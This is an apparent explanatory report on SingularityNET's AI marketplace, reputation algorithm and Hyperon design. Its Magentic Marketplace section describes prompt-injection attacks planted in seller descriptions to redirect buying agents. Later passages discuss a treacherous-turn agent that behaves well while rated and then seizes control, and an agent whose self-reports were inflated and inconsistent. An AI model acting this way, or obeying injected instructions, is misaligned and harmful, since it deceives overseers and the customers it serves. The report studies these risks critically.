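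The payments in the Sophia example would work with the current software. Agent A needs separate channels to B and C, since a channel has only one recipient. Agent A's owner has to deposit the tokens, but the escrow contract lets the owner name a separate key for signing authorizations. Agent A can then spend from its channels without having the key to the owner's other funds. If it malfunctions and keeps calling the transcriber, it can lose only what is in that channel. This limit is one of the better reasons to give a program a payment channel rather than a credit card.

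Finding B and C is harder. Agent A can search the Registry for a tag such as "transcription," but the tag does not show whether a service can handle Portuguese or two people talking at once. In practice, Agent A's programmer would compare the services, choose two and write their names into the code.

The seller sets a price, and the daemon rejects any request that does not add that price to the running total. A program can compare prices and choose another seller, which is enough for a market, but the software has no procedure for two agents to negotiate over an unusual job.

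Agent A must also turn B's output into something C can use. B may return a list of sentences with the time each was spoken, while C expects plain text. A programmer can fix that in a few minutes, but the founders envision programs doing it unaided, for services the programs' makers had never heard of. SingularityNET plans to solve this with AI-DSL, a formal language for describing AI services, which it says is meant "to enable autonomous interoperability" between them. The project is written in MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language.

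API Evangelist's *SingularityNET*, an outside profile of the platform's programming interfaces, finds documentation that a person can read but "little a machine or agent can consume without scraping." This is a strange gap for a marketplace whose intended customers are programs. It may matter less than it would have in 2017, because current language models can often read documentation written for people and write the connecting code themselves, though those models might come from the companies SingularityNET set out to compete with.

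Even with a perfect description language, Agent A would still have to judge the work it bought. If B leaves out half of the video, C will write a fluent summary of the other half, and all the payments will go through.

### What the blockchain guarantees

The blockchain gives reasonably strong guarantees about listings and payments. Anyone can read the Registry and see which account published an entry. A seller cannot collect more than the customer signed for, and a customer cannot promise the tokens in one channel to two sellers. These guarantees depend on the contracts having no serious bugs and on people keeping their signing keys safe.

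None of this applies to the AI, which runs off-chain. The daemon forwards requests to any address the seller enters. A dishonest seller could connect it to a program that returns the customer's words unchanged, and the payment would still clear. The daemon has a setting that does this, which SingularityNET reserves mostly for testing.

A seller could advertise a large, expensive model and run a small, cheap one. The customer might not notice, particularly if the answers are usually good. The seller may not be running a model at all. The daemon can attach an access key to each request it forwards to a web service, so a seller can resell the output of another company's AI. Reselling is legitimate, but it matters for a project that wants to reduce the power of large companies. A hundred independent sellers on the Registry could all be sending their requests to the same data center, and the blockchain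 would still list them separately.

Subcontracting makes this worse. *An Overview of Blockchain Integration with Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, an early review of the field, pointed out in 2018 that the algorithms might be a "black box" for the user.<br>

In the 2018 overview's example, a program looks for profanity in news stories and needs a translation service for the foreign ones. If the translation service tones down the swearing, the customer gets a clean report and can't tell which program failed. The blockchain can show that one account paid another, but not what either program did with the text.

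The contracts do not check whether a service is safe. A service that writes fraudulent emails can have a valid listing, accurate prices and a perfect payment record. The daemon has a setting that limits access to approved users while a service is under review, so they can test it before the public uses it. But the seller controls the server and can replace the program after the review ends.

Other designers have tried to build quality checks into the market itself. *SAKSHI* (2023), a proposal for a decentralized AI platform, assumes that buyers cannot trust suppliers and lists low-quality results from a poor model among the main obstacles. It would use a pool of independent "challenger" computers to test whether suppliers provide the quality they promised.

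According to CryptoNewz's *SingularityNET, Mind Network Launch ASI Hub for Secure AI Services*, SingularityNET partnered with the blockchain project Mina Protocol to explore zero-knowledge proofs in the marketplace. With such a proof, a seller could in principle show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. This would guard against sellers secretly swapping models, but it would not show that the answer was correct or that the model was safe to use. Until something like this is in place, customers have to rely on free trials, their own tests and the seller's reputation.

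### The platform in late 2026

The marketplace is still running, though its developer portal still labels it a beta more than seven years after it opened. The ASI Alliance's *Developer Community* page directs programmers there for AI services. Work on the underlying software has also continued. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded a change to the daemon's code on 1 March 2026. SingularityNET's *Releases* page for the command-line tool lists mostly maintenance, such as support for a newer version of Python and for small devices that store signing keys.

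The marketplace has largely moved from AGIX to FET. Version 3.0.0 of the command-line tool added support for FET, and users pay for services with it, according to *SingularityNET*, an entry in Alchemy's directory for blockchain developers. But SingularityNET still tells developers on its products page that they will collect AGIX, and its GitHub description of the daemon refers to "AGI tokens," the original name.

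AGIX itself is still traded. Johansen (2026), in *SingularityNET (AGIX) Hits 24-Hour Trading Volume of $121.83 Thousand*, put its total market value at $87.38 million on 13 September. The day's trading volume was about one seven-hundredth of that, so a large holder would struggle to sell near the quoted price.

These token changes also show a limit to the idea that nobody can rewrite the rules. SingularityNET could not edit the old contracts, but it could publish new ones and point its software at them. Its contracts page lists three generations of the Registry and the escrow on Ethereum's main network, two for the original AGI token and one for AGIX. The daemon looks up the Registry's address automatically unless the seller enters a different one. A seller who disagreed with a change could keep using the old contracts, but would probably have few customers there.

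ASI:Cloud, which SingularityNET runs with CUDOS, is a more conventional business. It offers open models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, so programmers can switch to it without rewriting much of their code. A December 2025 press release (Chainwire, 2025) listed prices from $0.07 per million input tokens (here, fragments of text rather than cryptocurrency). Customers can pay in FET or in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money. The release names Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma among the models. The service may be cheap and useful, but it depends on large companies continuing to give their models away.

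ASI:Chain, the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance's own blockchain, is at a much earlier stage. It is a "blockDAG," in which computers can add several blocks of transactions at the same time instead of adding them one at a time to a single chain. The alliance hopes that this will let it serve billions of agents. In November 2025, the alliance opened a development network, or DevNet, where programmers can create accounts, try out applications and transfer what it calls "test assets." Chainwire's *ASI:Chain DevNet Launches With New Infrastructure for Autonomous Agents* (2025) presented the DevNet as early access for developers.

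ASI:Chain was still a DevNet in April 2026, when BlockEden.xyz's *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* (2026) described the main network as still to come. Alchemy's entry also lists the chain as something SingularityNET is building. A companion product, ASI:Create, began a closed trial in February 2026. It gives developers shared workspaces where they can build agents and connect them to computing power and services, so the founders' subcontracting agents may get their first proper test there.

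The alliance says ASI:Chain will keep transparent records of "who changed what, when and why." These records could help trace a fault through a chain of subcontractors, provided the agents log their work honestly. But a seller who connects a private server to ASI:Chain could still swap the model running on it, as on Ethereum.

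## How ratings and incentives are meant to favour beneficial AI

The blockchain records who paid whom but not whether the work was good, so SingularityNET planned to have customers rate services and to pay extra tokens for work that the community considered beneficial. These ratings and rewards are the closest thing to a safety measure in the marketplace's design. SingularityNET's 2019 whitepaper lists a network "designed to incentivize and reward beneficial players" among its key goals.

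### Ratings, votes and benefit tokens

According to the SingularityNET profile on Built on Cardano, the whitepaper's plan is for customers to rate each service in the marketplace app. A developer with poor ratings would get less business and, if the ratings fell too low, would lose the right to vote on how the network is run.

The plan also sets aside a percentage of the network's tokens as "benefit tokens" to pay for benefit tasks. The community chooses these tasks with "benefit votes," which voters receive every month. Any agent that can do an approved task and has a high enough rating earns benefit tokens by doing it.

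The voters therefore decide what counts as beneficial. They are token holders whose reputation is above a set minimum, and the SingularityNET Foundation must approve any change to the network that they vote for. The only standard in the profile is that a task should be "beneficial to some part of society." A program that helps landlords turn away risky tenants would meet it. Benefit tokens reward beneficial work but don't penalize harmful work. An agent could earn them by analyzing tumor scans while also writing fraudulent emails, and its rating would stay high as long as the fraudsters were satisfied.

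SingularityNET's token allocations suggest that the plan lost importance. According to HackerNoon's *A Better Insight of SingularityNET*, the original billion tokens included a pool of 200 million, which the company meant to pay out over ten years to agents for taking part in the network, a looser requirement than doing good. By 2023, *AGIX digital asset info*, an information sheet from the Korean exchange Coinone, listed 3% of the tokens for a "Reputation Wallet" and 30% for Deep Funding, SingularityNET's grant program, but no allocation for benefit tokens. Deep Funding may have taken over part of their role, since its community votes on what to support. However, it pays people to build things, whereas benefit tokens would have paid agents to carry out tasks.

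### The reputation algorithm

Anton Kolonin, a researcher at SingularityNET, has worked on its reputation system since 2018, for much of that time with Goertzel. *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic design, which resembles PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. Just as PageRank gives more weight to links from important pages, the reputation system gives more weight to ratings from raters who have a good reputation and paid a lot for the service.

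In its simplest form, the score that an agent earns in one period, such as a day, is:

ΔRᵢ = Σⱼ (Fᵢⱼ × Gᵢⱼ × Rⱼ) ÷ Σⱼ (Gᵢⱼ × Rⱼ)

- ΔRᵢ is the score of agent i for the period.
- Σⱼ means "add up over all raters j."
- Fᵢⱼ is the rating that rater j gave the agent, here from 0 (useless) to 1 (excellent).
- Gᵢⱼ is the amount that rater j paid.
- Rⱼ is rater j's own reputation, or standing, at the end of the previous period.

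This is an average in which each rating has a weight, the payment times the rater's standing. The system then mixes the new score with the old reputation:

new Rᵢ = C × old Rᵢ + (1 − C) × ΔRᵢ

C is the system's "conservatism", a number between 0 and 1, and a high C makes reputations change slowly. This mixing rule comes from *A Reputation System for Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019), which also gives newcomers a default reputation and lets the reputation of inactive agents drift toward a fixed value.

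The 2019 version leaves out the division, so an agent's score is a total instead of an average, and then rescales the totals so that the top agent gets 1. A busy seller can therefore outrank a better one with fewer sales. A rating of 0 from a cheated customer doesn't lower the seller's total unless the operator switches on an option that turns the lowest ratings into negative numbers.

Kolonin and his colleagues wanted the algorithm to catch swindlers and also to give credit reliably to the agents that deserved it. They thought AGI might emerge from a network of interacting agents, and that such a network would need a reliable way to assign credit. They also proposed "Proof-of-Reputation," in which members with better reputations have more influence over what the network accepts as true. This influence depends on computing power in Bitcoin and on wealth in other blockchains.

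### A cheat with twenty accounts

Suppose three customers rate a program that summarizes medical records. The numbers are invented.

| Customer | Rating | Payment | Standing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.25 | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Clinic | 0.5 | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Student | 1.0 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |

The simple average of the ratings is 0.58. The weighted score is lower, (22.5 + 15 + 2) ÷ 122, or 0.32, because the hospital gave the program a low rating and the hospital's rating counts the most.

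The seller now opens twenty fake accounts. Each new account starts with a standing of 0.1, and all twenty give the program a perfect 1.0. *Webs of Trust*, a study of decentralized reputation, calls creating many fake users a Sybil attack.

| Situation | Simple average | Weighted by payment | Weighted by payment and standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three real customers | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Plus 20 fake accounts that pay 1 token each | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
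| Plus 20 fake accounts that pay 100 tokens each | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| The same accounts, once their standing has reached 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Weighting stops the cheap attack almost completely. It fails against a seller who spends more, and fails entirely if that seller is also patient. The expensive attack also costs less than it seems to, because the fake accounts pay their 2,000 tokens to the seller who owns the accounts. He can reuse the same 100 tokens twenty times and lose only the transaction fees.

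A low starting standing helps limit the attack, but it also gives honest newcomers little influence. With a starting standing of 0.5, which Kolonin's team later preferred, the expensive attack would push the score to 0.93 on the first day.

### What the simulations found

In February 2019, Kolonin and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated market of 1,000 agents over six months. They used nine buyers for every seller, a ratio they chose after studying 16 real online marketplaces. One agent in five was a scammer. The scammers gave each other perfect ratings and made ten times as many transactions as honest agents. An honest purchase was worth 100 times as much as a fake one in a "healthy" market, and only ten times as much in an "unhealthy" one.

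Honest buyers lost 1.1% of their spending to scammers both without a reputation system and with ordinary ratings that ignored payment. Weighting ratings by payment cut the loss to 0.1% in the healthy market, where cheats spend very little on fake purchases, but only to 0.8% in the unhealthy one. As in the example above, the system protected buyers less when cheats spent more on fake purchases. The simulation's designers conceded that cheats could fool the system if they spent nearly as much as honest buyers, and that in very unhealthy markets it might be safer not to use a reputation system. They also accepted that some honest buyers have to suffer before their ratings can warn the rest.

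*A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019) followed in May with a more realistic simulation, in which buyers had shopping lists, different tastes and some loyalty to sellers they knew. In healthy markets, the better settings cut losses from 0.06% of honest spending to 0.03% or 0.04%. In unhealthy markets, the best settings made almost no difference, and one bad combination raised losses to 1.32%, about twenty times what buyers lost with no system. None of the simulated buyers were also sellers, so nobody rated them. The team therefore dropped buyers' reputations from the formula and relied on payment alone.

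Their next attempt, *A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2022), restored it in another form by giving buyers more weight the longer they had been on the market or the more they had spent there. The scammers now made fake purchases that matched real ones in size and frequency, and they regularly dropped their old accounts and came back under new names. The table shows the share of honest buyers' spending that went to scammers, by how long the scammers kept each identity.

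| System | 182 days | 92 days | 30 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| Ordinary ratings | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Weighted by payment | 2.3% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Also weighted by time on the market | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Also weighted by total spending | 2.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

These are good results against scammers who change identities at least every ten days. Their accounts were too new to have much influence, and losses fell by over 90%. But the simulation lasted half a year, so scammers on the 182-day schedule kept the same identity throughout, and even the best system prevented only about two fifths of the losses they caused. Ordinary ratings were worse than no ratings in every case.

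How buyers use the scores also matters. *A Reputation System for Market Security and Equity* (Kolonin, Duong and colleagues, 2022) compared buyers who always chose the top-rated seller with buyers who spread their purchases in proportion to reputation, in a market where most agents both bought and sold. Spreading purchases produced higher average satisfaction (0.89 against 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1) and a fairer distribution of business, which would suit a project that wants to avoid concentrating power. In the May 2019 simulation, however, buyers who always chose the top seller were more satisfied, so the benefit seems to depend on the kind of market.

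There is less evidence from real data. Kolonin's team compared the scores of Steemit accounts with blacklists and lists of well-known users, and the accounts they expected to be reputable tended to keep their scores longer. *Application of Liquid Rank Reputation System for Content Recommendation* (2022) uses the algorithm to find opinion leaders on cryptocurrency Twitter, which tests influence more than honesty.

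### When the customers are AI agents

The honest buyers in these simulations always recognize a scam after paying for it and always give it the lowest rating. Real AI buyers are easier to fool. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some language models looked for a restaurant or a building contractor on behalf of a customer, and others answered for the businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at the lowest price, at a place with outdoor seating and live music.

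The researchers then let some businesses cheat in their own descriptions by inventing credentials, such as a mention in the Michelin Guide, making up glowing reviews, or warning that competitors' food was contaminated. The most direct tactic was prompt injection, hiding commands to the buyer's AI in ordinary text. In one version, the business told the AI that it must always choose this restaurant. In a stronger one, it falsely claimed that the FBI was investigating the others.

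Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all the manipulation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly did well. With these two, the cheating business typically received less than one payment out of a possible three, although Gemini had some trouble with the stronger prompt injection. OpenAI's older GPT-4o and two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, did badly. Prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business, and fake credentials and reviews also misled the two small models.

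All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to trick. But an open marketplace lets anyone connect an agent, including one that runs a small, cheap model. SingularityNET's sellers also write their own service descriptions, which is where Bansal and colleagues placed the attacks.

Even the stronger models chose poorly when buying. Models took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third, so the fastest seller had an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the value that customers got from the market, after subtracting what they paid, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

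The simulated market had no reputation system, so the experiment does not show whether one would have helped. But it suggests that ratings from AI customers may be unreliable. A buyer that takes the first acceptable offer does not know whether the others were better, and one that believes a fake award may well overrate its meal.

### From satisfied customers to the good of humanity

Even if these problems were solved and every rating were honest and competent, a high score would only mean that paying customers were happy. That is some evidence that a program is useful, but little evidence of how it affects everyone else.

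A program that writes fake product reviews, for example, pleases the companies that hire it, but the shoppers it misleads never appear in the ledger. Weighting ratings by payment makes this worse, because the formula multiplies a complaint from a shopper who paid nothing by zero. The 2018 design partly addressed this by also letting members rate each other without a transaction and back their ratings with money. However, the people with the most to lose from a harmful AI may not have much money to put up, and may not know that the network exists.

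Harm can also appear late. A program that reads X-rays might miss one cancer in fifty, and its customers would give it excellent ratings for years. The algorithm gives recent ratings more weight than old ones. With C at 0.5 and daily updates, a reputation from ten days ago makes up less than a thousandth of the current one. This weighting helps when a good service suddenly turns bad, but by the time the missed cancers are discovered, the seller may have abandoned the account and opened a new one, a trick called whitewashing. Kolonin and colleagues described an alternative that recalculates every reputation from the full history, so it can include later corrections, but they warned that it would be slow and take a lot of computation.

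The hardest case for a rating system is a capable agent that behaves well because people are rating it, a commercial version of Bostrom's treacherous turn. Ratings cannot detect such an agent in advance, and customers can mark it down only after it misbehaves. That works for a translator that starts to cut corners, but not for an agent whose first bad act is to seize control of a power grid. A reputation system that gives well-rated members more say over the network would also give such an agent more power while it behaves well.

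In *A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies*, Kolonin and fellow designers warned that a hostile AI could quickly take over a community of AIs, whether it had turned against people by itself or a few people were using it against everyone else. As their main safeguards, they proposed making all ratings and reputations open, so that anyone could audit them for cheating, and giving ratings by humans "unconditional precedence" over ratings by AI systems.

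Audits and human precedence are both sensible, but neither goes far enough. An audit can reveal a ring of accounts that praise each other, but an agent that behaves well now in order to do harm later has nothing suspicious in its ratings. Human precedence has no term in the team's formulas, and it requires a way to tell people from programs on a network that allows anonymous accounts. It also leaves the basic problem in place, because a human customer can be just as happy as an AI with a service that harms someone else.

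### What SingularityNET has put into use

SingularityNET seems never to have deployed the full algorithm. In November 2025, the GitHub page for its *Reputation* software still described it as an "early pre-alpha proof-of-concept," discouraged production use and listed no finished releases. The marketplace's plan for customer ratings is much simpler than the system in the papers.

More recent work has focused on people, especially on how much say each person should have over grants. In 2023 the consultancy Photrek delivered *SingularityNET Community Contribution Scores Final Report*, on a tool that scores members for their contributions. Photrek only explored extending the tool to computers on a network. *Reputation & Voting Weight System*, a requirements document for Deep Funding, describes a system that would count contributions other than money when setting the weight of each vote. This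 would not make the AI services safer, though it could make the grant program fairer.

Znidar and Kolonin (2026), in *Extending Liquid Rank Toward Multi-Source Reputation Aggregation*, extend the algorithm to include reputations from outside the network, such as one based on a successful identity check. In their example, passing the check immediately raises an account from an average reputation of 0.5 to 0.6, even though it has done no work. This is probably the most useful improvement so far, because an identity check would make fake accounts more expensive. But eight years after the first design, Znidar and Kolonin still call for simulations of how well the system resists manipulation before anyone uses it in the real world.

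## Hyperon, the AGI system meant to run on the network

SingularityNET's founders have pursued two routes to AGI. In the first, thousands of narrow AI programs buy services from each other on the network's marketplace until general intelligence emerges from their interactions, without anyone designing it. In the second, a team designs an AGI system called Hyperon, and the network provides it with computers, customers and tools.

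In its 2017 press release, the company hoped an AGI would emerge "within the market network." By 2023, its plans centered on Hyperon. Jan Horlings, SingularityNET's chief product officer, expected Hyperon to be "a very sophisticated and general AI service" on the marketplace, according to Goertzel and colleagues in *OpenCog Hyperon*. The smaller services would be its plug-ins. Hyperon could rent a stranger's translation program as a tool, for example, whereas under the earlier plan that program would have been one part of an AGI that nobody had designed.

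Goertzel's theory of intelligence suggests a reason for the change. According to *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, a mind with limited computing power relies heavily on "cognitive synergy," in which different kinds of learning share partial results and help each other when they get stuck. Sellers on the marketplace share only their finished answers, so it lacks this synergy, which Goertzel considers essential.

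In summer 2026, Goertzel returned to emergence in a different form. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), he proposed linking a hundred or so groups of Hyperon-based agents into a "metahive," where they would constantly exchange lessons and ask each other for advice. He hopes the result will be a decentralized "global brain." But the agents would already be elaborate, with memory and reasoning, so much less of the system's intelligence would have to emerge from their interactions.

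### AtomSpace and MeTTa

Hyperon stores its knowledge in AtomSpace, a database structured as a network. An ordinary knowledge graph links one thing to another, as in "Anna owns the dog." AtomSpace is a "metagraph," in which a link can join any number of items and can also point to other links. It can therefore store "Marek doubts that Anna owns the dog," in which Marek's doubt points to the link between Anna and the dog. Programmers can attach labels, such as a probability, to any part of the graph.

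The programs are stored in the same graph. Their language, MeTTa, is new in Hyperon. *Meta-MeTTa* (Meredith, Goertzel and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a language in which both people and AGIs write the behavior of AGIs. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) presents it as the lowest level of Hyperon's thinking, on which programmers would build simpler languages for everyday use. Goertzel had long considered new languages a trap for AGI researchers, who tend to find after 30 years that they have spent their careers on the language. He made an exception for MeTTa because his team had already built prototypes and knew what it needed.

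Here is a short MeTTa program, adapted from one in the 2023 overview:

```
(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))
(Fact (Human Plato))
(Fact (Human Hypatia))
! (match &self (, (Implies $a $b) (Fact $a)) (Inferred $b))
```

The first three lines store a rule and two facts. Names that begin with a dollar sign are variables, which can stand for anything. The exclamation mark means "run this now," and `match` searches `&self`, the graph that holds the program. The comma requires two matches that fit together, a rule that leads from `$a` to `$b` and a fact that matches `$a`. The rule about humans fits, with `$a` as "x is human" and `$b` as "x is mortal." The fact about Plato fills in x, so the program returns `(Inferred (Mortal Plato))`, and it returns the same conclusion for Hypatia.

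The last line is a general rule of inference. It isn't specific to people or death, so it would work equally well on a rule about metals and a fact about copper. It is also an expression like any other, so another program can look it up, reason about it and replace it. MeTTa has functions for adding and removing parts of the graph, so a program can rewrite itself completely.

MeTTa can also work backwards. Suppose the graph contains the rules that anything that croaks and eats flies is a frog and that frogs are green. It also contains the facts that Fritz croaks and eats flies. If a user asks what is green, MeTTa returns Fritz. If the user asks whether Sam is green, MeTTa returns the open question of whether Sam croaks and eats flies, rather than "no," because the graph has no information about Sam.

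This flexibility can make code hard to read and easy to break. Adam Vandervorst, one of the developers, points out that MeTTa has so few fixed words that a programmer can rename even the equals sign. With a few such changes, a definition from arithmetic becomes `(If (Has $money) (make $money))`. He also mentions a developer who used the comma to mean a pair, and whose code stopped working when the team gave the comma its current meaning. For human programmers this is a nuisance that better editing tools can reduce, but it is more worrying in a system that may one day rewrite its own code, because somebody will have to read the result.

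### Logic, evolution and neural networks

Several kinds of AI would work on this graph at once. Probabilistic logic combines uncertain statements and calculates how certain the conclusion is. Evolutionary program learning generates many small programs, keeps the best and varies them. Neural networks process data such as language and images, and an attention system allocates computing time among parts of the graph.

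Rejuve Biotech, a company in SingularityNET's circle, has studied flies that live five to eight times longer than normal ones, and wants to know which of their advantages might carry over to people. In a hypothetical example of how Hyperon might help, a language model reads the literature and stores uncertain claims about genes. The evolutionary search looks for a small program that predicts a fly's lifespan, and finds one that depends on a particular gene. The logic system then connects that gene to its human counterpart and estimates whether it matters in people. If the logic system makes little progress because there are millions of possible chains of reasoning, the attention system can direct it to genes that the evolutionary search has already found useful. Goertzel and colleagues thought logic would be particularly valuable in this research because there is too little data for the usual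 deep learning methods.

These different methods need something in common for the system to run at a reasonable speed. In 2020 Goertzel worked out that each of them could be approximated by two operations on a metagraph. Folding combines many pieces into one result, as when a cashier adds up a bill. Unfolding grows a structure from a starting point, as when a chess player lists the possible moves from a position. If the MeTTa interpreter does both quickly, every method built on them benefits. His 2021 overview adds the mathematical condition that grouping must not affect the result, as in addition, where (2 + 3) + 4 equals 2 + (3 + 4). This is a sensible way to organize software, but doing these operations quickly is not evidence that the system as a whole will think.

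Neural networks fit least well into Hyperon. Hyperon can wrap one so that other programs query it as if it were part of AtomSpace. The wrapper turns a pattern with a blank in it into a question in plain English and returns the network's answer as an expression. However, the network's contents stay outside the graph, so the logic system can't inspect how the network arrived at its answer. Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, a second-hand summary of a later design document, mentions another option that would run neural networks inside the graph.

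### Spreading Hyperon over many machines

A graph that holds as much information as a language model has learned won't fit on one computer, so Andre Luiz de Senna, who also worked on Hyperon's predecessors, led the design of a distributed AtomSpace. His team tested it on five servers, using 300 million nodes and links and some simple AI programs. He called the response times "encouraging," but the 2023 overview gives no figures for them.

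Hyperon's programmers can write patterns that specify what each machine keeps in its own memory. Databases usually assume that a program will soon need the data it used recently, or data stored next to it, but neither is a good guide to what a train of thought will need next.

In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel requires a decentralized system to have many owners, no heavy central control and a shared language for its programs. Five servers run by one team are therefore distributed but not decentralized. Owners who don't trust each other also need ways to keep secrets and check each other's work. For secrecy, Goertzel and colleagues planned to give MeTTa "sealed terms" that outsiders could not probe.

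They turned to Greg Meredith for checking. His company, F1R3FLY.io, is building a compiler from MeTTa to Rholang, a language for smart contracts. A user signs a program and sends it to one computer on the network. If the user's wallet has enough tokens to pay for the work, that computer translates the program, runs it and produces a log, which all the other computers verify. Every computer keeps a copy of the current state, so the network keeps working if one of them fails.

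Each step requires a lot of checking. Meredith put the speed at about 1,000 transactions, or completed exchanges of data, per second for each processor. This is ample for payments, but a large neural network may do billions of calculations to produce one word, so most of the AI would probably run elsewhere in practice. Meredith's example of a well-spread network has machines in Amazon's, Google's and IBM's clouds. No single company could shut that network down, but the hardware would still belong to the kind of company that SingularityNET wants to make less powerful.

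Goertzel and colleagues also concede that Hyperon "can operate perfectly well" without any of these decentralized tools, so a company or an army could run it privately.

### Where good values would come from

One chapter of Goertzel's debate with the AI-risk commentator Liron Shapira is titled "Alignment Is Just Good Parenting" on Shapira's site. The more technical 2023 overview of Hyperon proposes giving the system a "brain lobe" made from a language model trained to imitate ordinary moral judgment. Before acting, Hyperon would use this lobe to rate how good or bad the action is by common human standards. Getting a good rating would also be one of its top-level goals.

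Goertzel based this on experiments in which GPT-4, Llama and other models predicted what highly ethical people would do better than most individuals could. He concluded that an AGI would have no trouble knowing human ethics. He may be right, but as he also observed, people usually know the right thing to do and put their own interests first anyway. An AGI could do the same if its other goals outweigh the ethical one. Someone could also get a wrong verdict from the lobe by describing the situation misleadingly, so Goertzel wanted the logic system to check the lobe's verdicts.

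Hyperon would also examine its own values. Its makers intend to encourage it to develop them "in the vicinity of" compassion, joy, growth and choice. An engineer building this would need to know how far from those four values is too far. The question becomes urgent once the system can change itself, which Goertzel and colleagues expect "fairly rapidly" after it passes the human level. Until then, its core algorithms would stay fixed.

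Nil Geisweiller, who leads the work on logic, is inspired by the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are extremely hard to find. He would start with tiny changes, such as adjusting one setting, and have the system learn from each success how to find the next proof. He also hopes that skill at proving things about the world will carry over to proofs about itself. Even if this works, a proof would show only that a change meets the makers' definition of improvement, so they would still have to define it well.

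Goertzel also expects that early work in health care, education, science and art will incline an AGI toward compassion, and that people will keep teaching it as it grows. He calls the link between this work and compassion "intuitive" and offers no experimental evidence for it.

The moral lobe is the closest of these ideas to a specification, because a competent team could build one today. GOLEM, Goertzel's design for a system that preserves its goals, is also described on paper, but it is too large to be practical. The rest are hopes that the system will follow the lobe's advice, that reflection will lead it toward compassion, and that doing beneficial work will give it a good character.

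The one story about self-reflection in a working system involves OmegaClaw, a software agent that runs on ordinary language models and uses AtomSpace as its memory. Patrick Hammer, a researcher at SingularityNET, built it in 2026. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel recounts a conversation with the first of these agents, Max Botnick. They discussed a paper on honesty that Goertzel had written with the help of several language models. Max objected that the paper assumed an agent could notice its own dishonesty, whereas a mind with separate compartments might hold contradictory beliefs in two of them and never compare the two. In an earlier audit, Max had written down seven beliefs about itself, and a colleague named Kevin had shown that some were inflated.

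Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about scheduled audits. It sets an upper limit on an agent's total dishonesty, expressed as a fraction. The denominator is λθ − B, where λ is the penalty for dishonesty, θ is the share of hidden contradictions that the audits expose, and B reflects the burden of putting things right. If θ is zero, no penalty is large enough to help. The numerator includes 2λζ, where ζ is the error in the audits. With the other terms fixed, raising the penalty lowers the limit toward 2ζ ÷ θ but never below it. An agent whose audits expose 10% of its contradictions could therefore remain twice as dishonest as one whose audits expose 20%, however severe the penalty, which is a good argument for having outsiders do the auditing.

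The story is weaker evidence that Hyperon makes AI honest. Max first reported that five of the seven beliefs were inflated and that only Kevin's challenge had caught them, but later in the conversation it said he had caught two. The post's subtitle describes the agent as reprogramming itself, yet Max told Goertzel that the new audits were not running in its main loop and called the scheduling system "dormant." The underlying language model may also have supplied most of the insight, and nobody tested this by running it without AtomSpace.

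### Published results

Searches of arXiv and the web in December 2026 found no score for Hyperon or OmegaClaw on any standard benchmark. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, lists results from nine developers for October and November 2026, but none for Hyperon.

The first alpha release came with no measurements either. Goertzel and colleagues had scheduled it for the end of March 2024, but the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance dates its launch to 13 November 2025, almost 20 months late. (IT Brief UK gives 19 November, but the alliance is the better source.) In its announcement, the alliance called AtomSpace and MeTTa "extremely fast and scalable." It said Hyperon was already fast at searching for patterns in sparse data, and that later modules would extend this to denser work. It didn't name a task or a competing system, or give any times in seconds.

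Goertzel acknowledged in summer 2026 that his team did not yet have a set of tests for general intelligence. He proposes ten test environments rather than a single score, because developers learn to game benchmarks. The environments include a maze, a robot garden, a place to prove theorems and a simulated society. His team's agents would add one mechanism at a time to a working system, compare the new version with the old one under the same conditions, and keep the mechanism only if it helps.

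Much of the plan is careful. For example, testers could give an agent that gets lost in the maze a perfect map to find out why. If it does well, its own map was the problem, and if not, its planning was. Tests would include new problems that nobody could have memorized, and deliberately bad agents, to check that they score badly. The team would also test all eight combinations of three mechanisms, from none to all three, to look for synergy.

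This last method becomes impossible with larger numbers of mechanisms, since 20 of them have more than a million combinations. Goertzel also raises the possibility that intelligence will jump only when all 20 work together. He answers that a good component should improve at least some results by itself. That is a reasonable test, though it would reject a component that only helps later. He calls the idea of agents that build better agents a "positive-feedback hypothesis" that "remains to be demonstrated," and he lists ways it could fail, including that the mechanisms may not work well together. His forecast for AGI has slipped from 2028 at the latest, in his 2025 interview, to 2029 in the debate with Shapira.

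### The case against relying on language models

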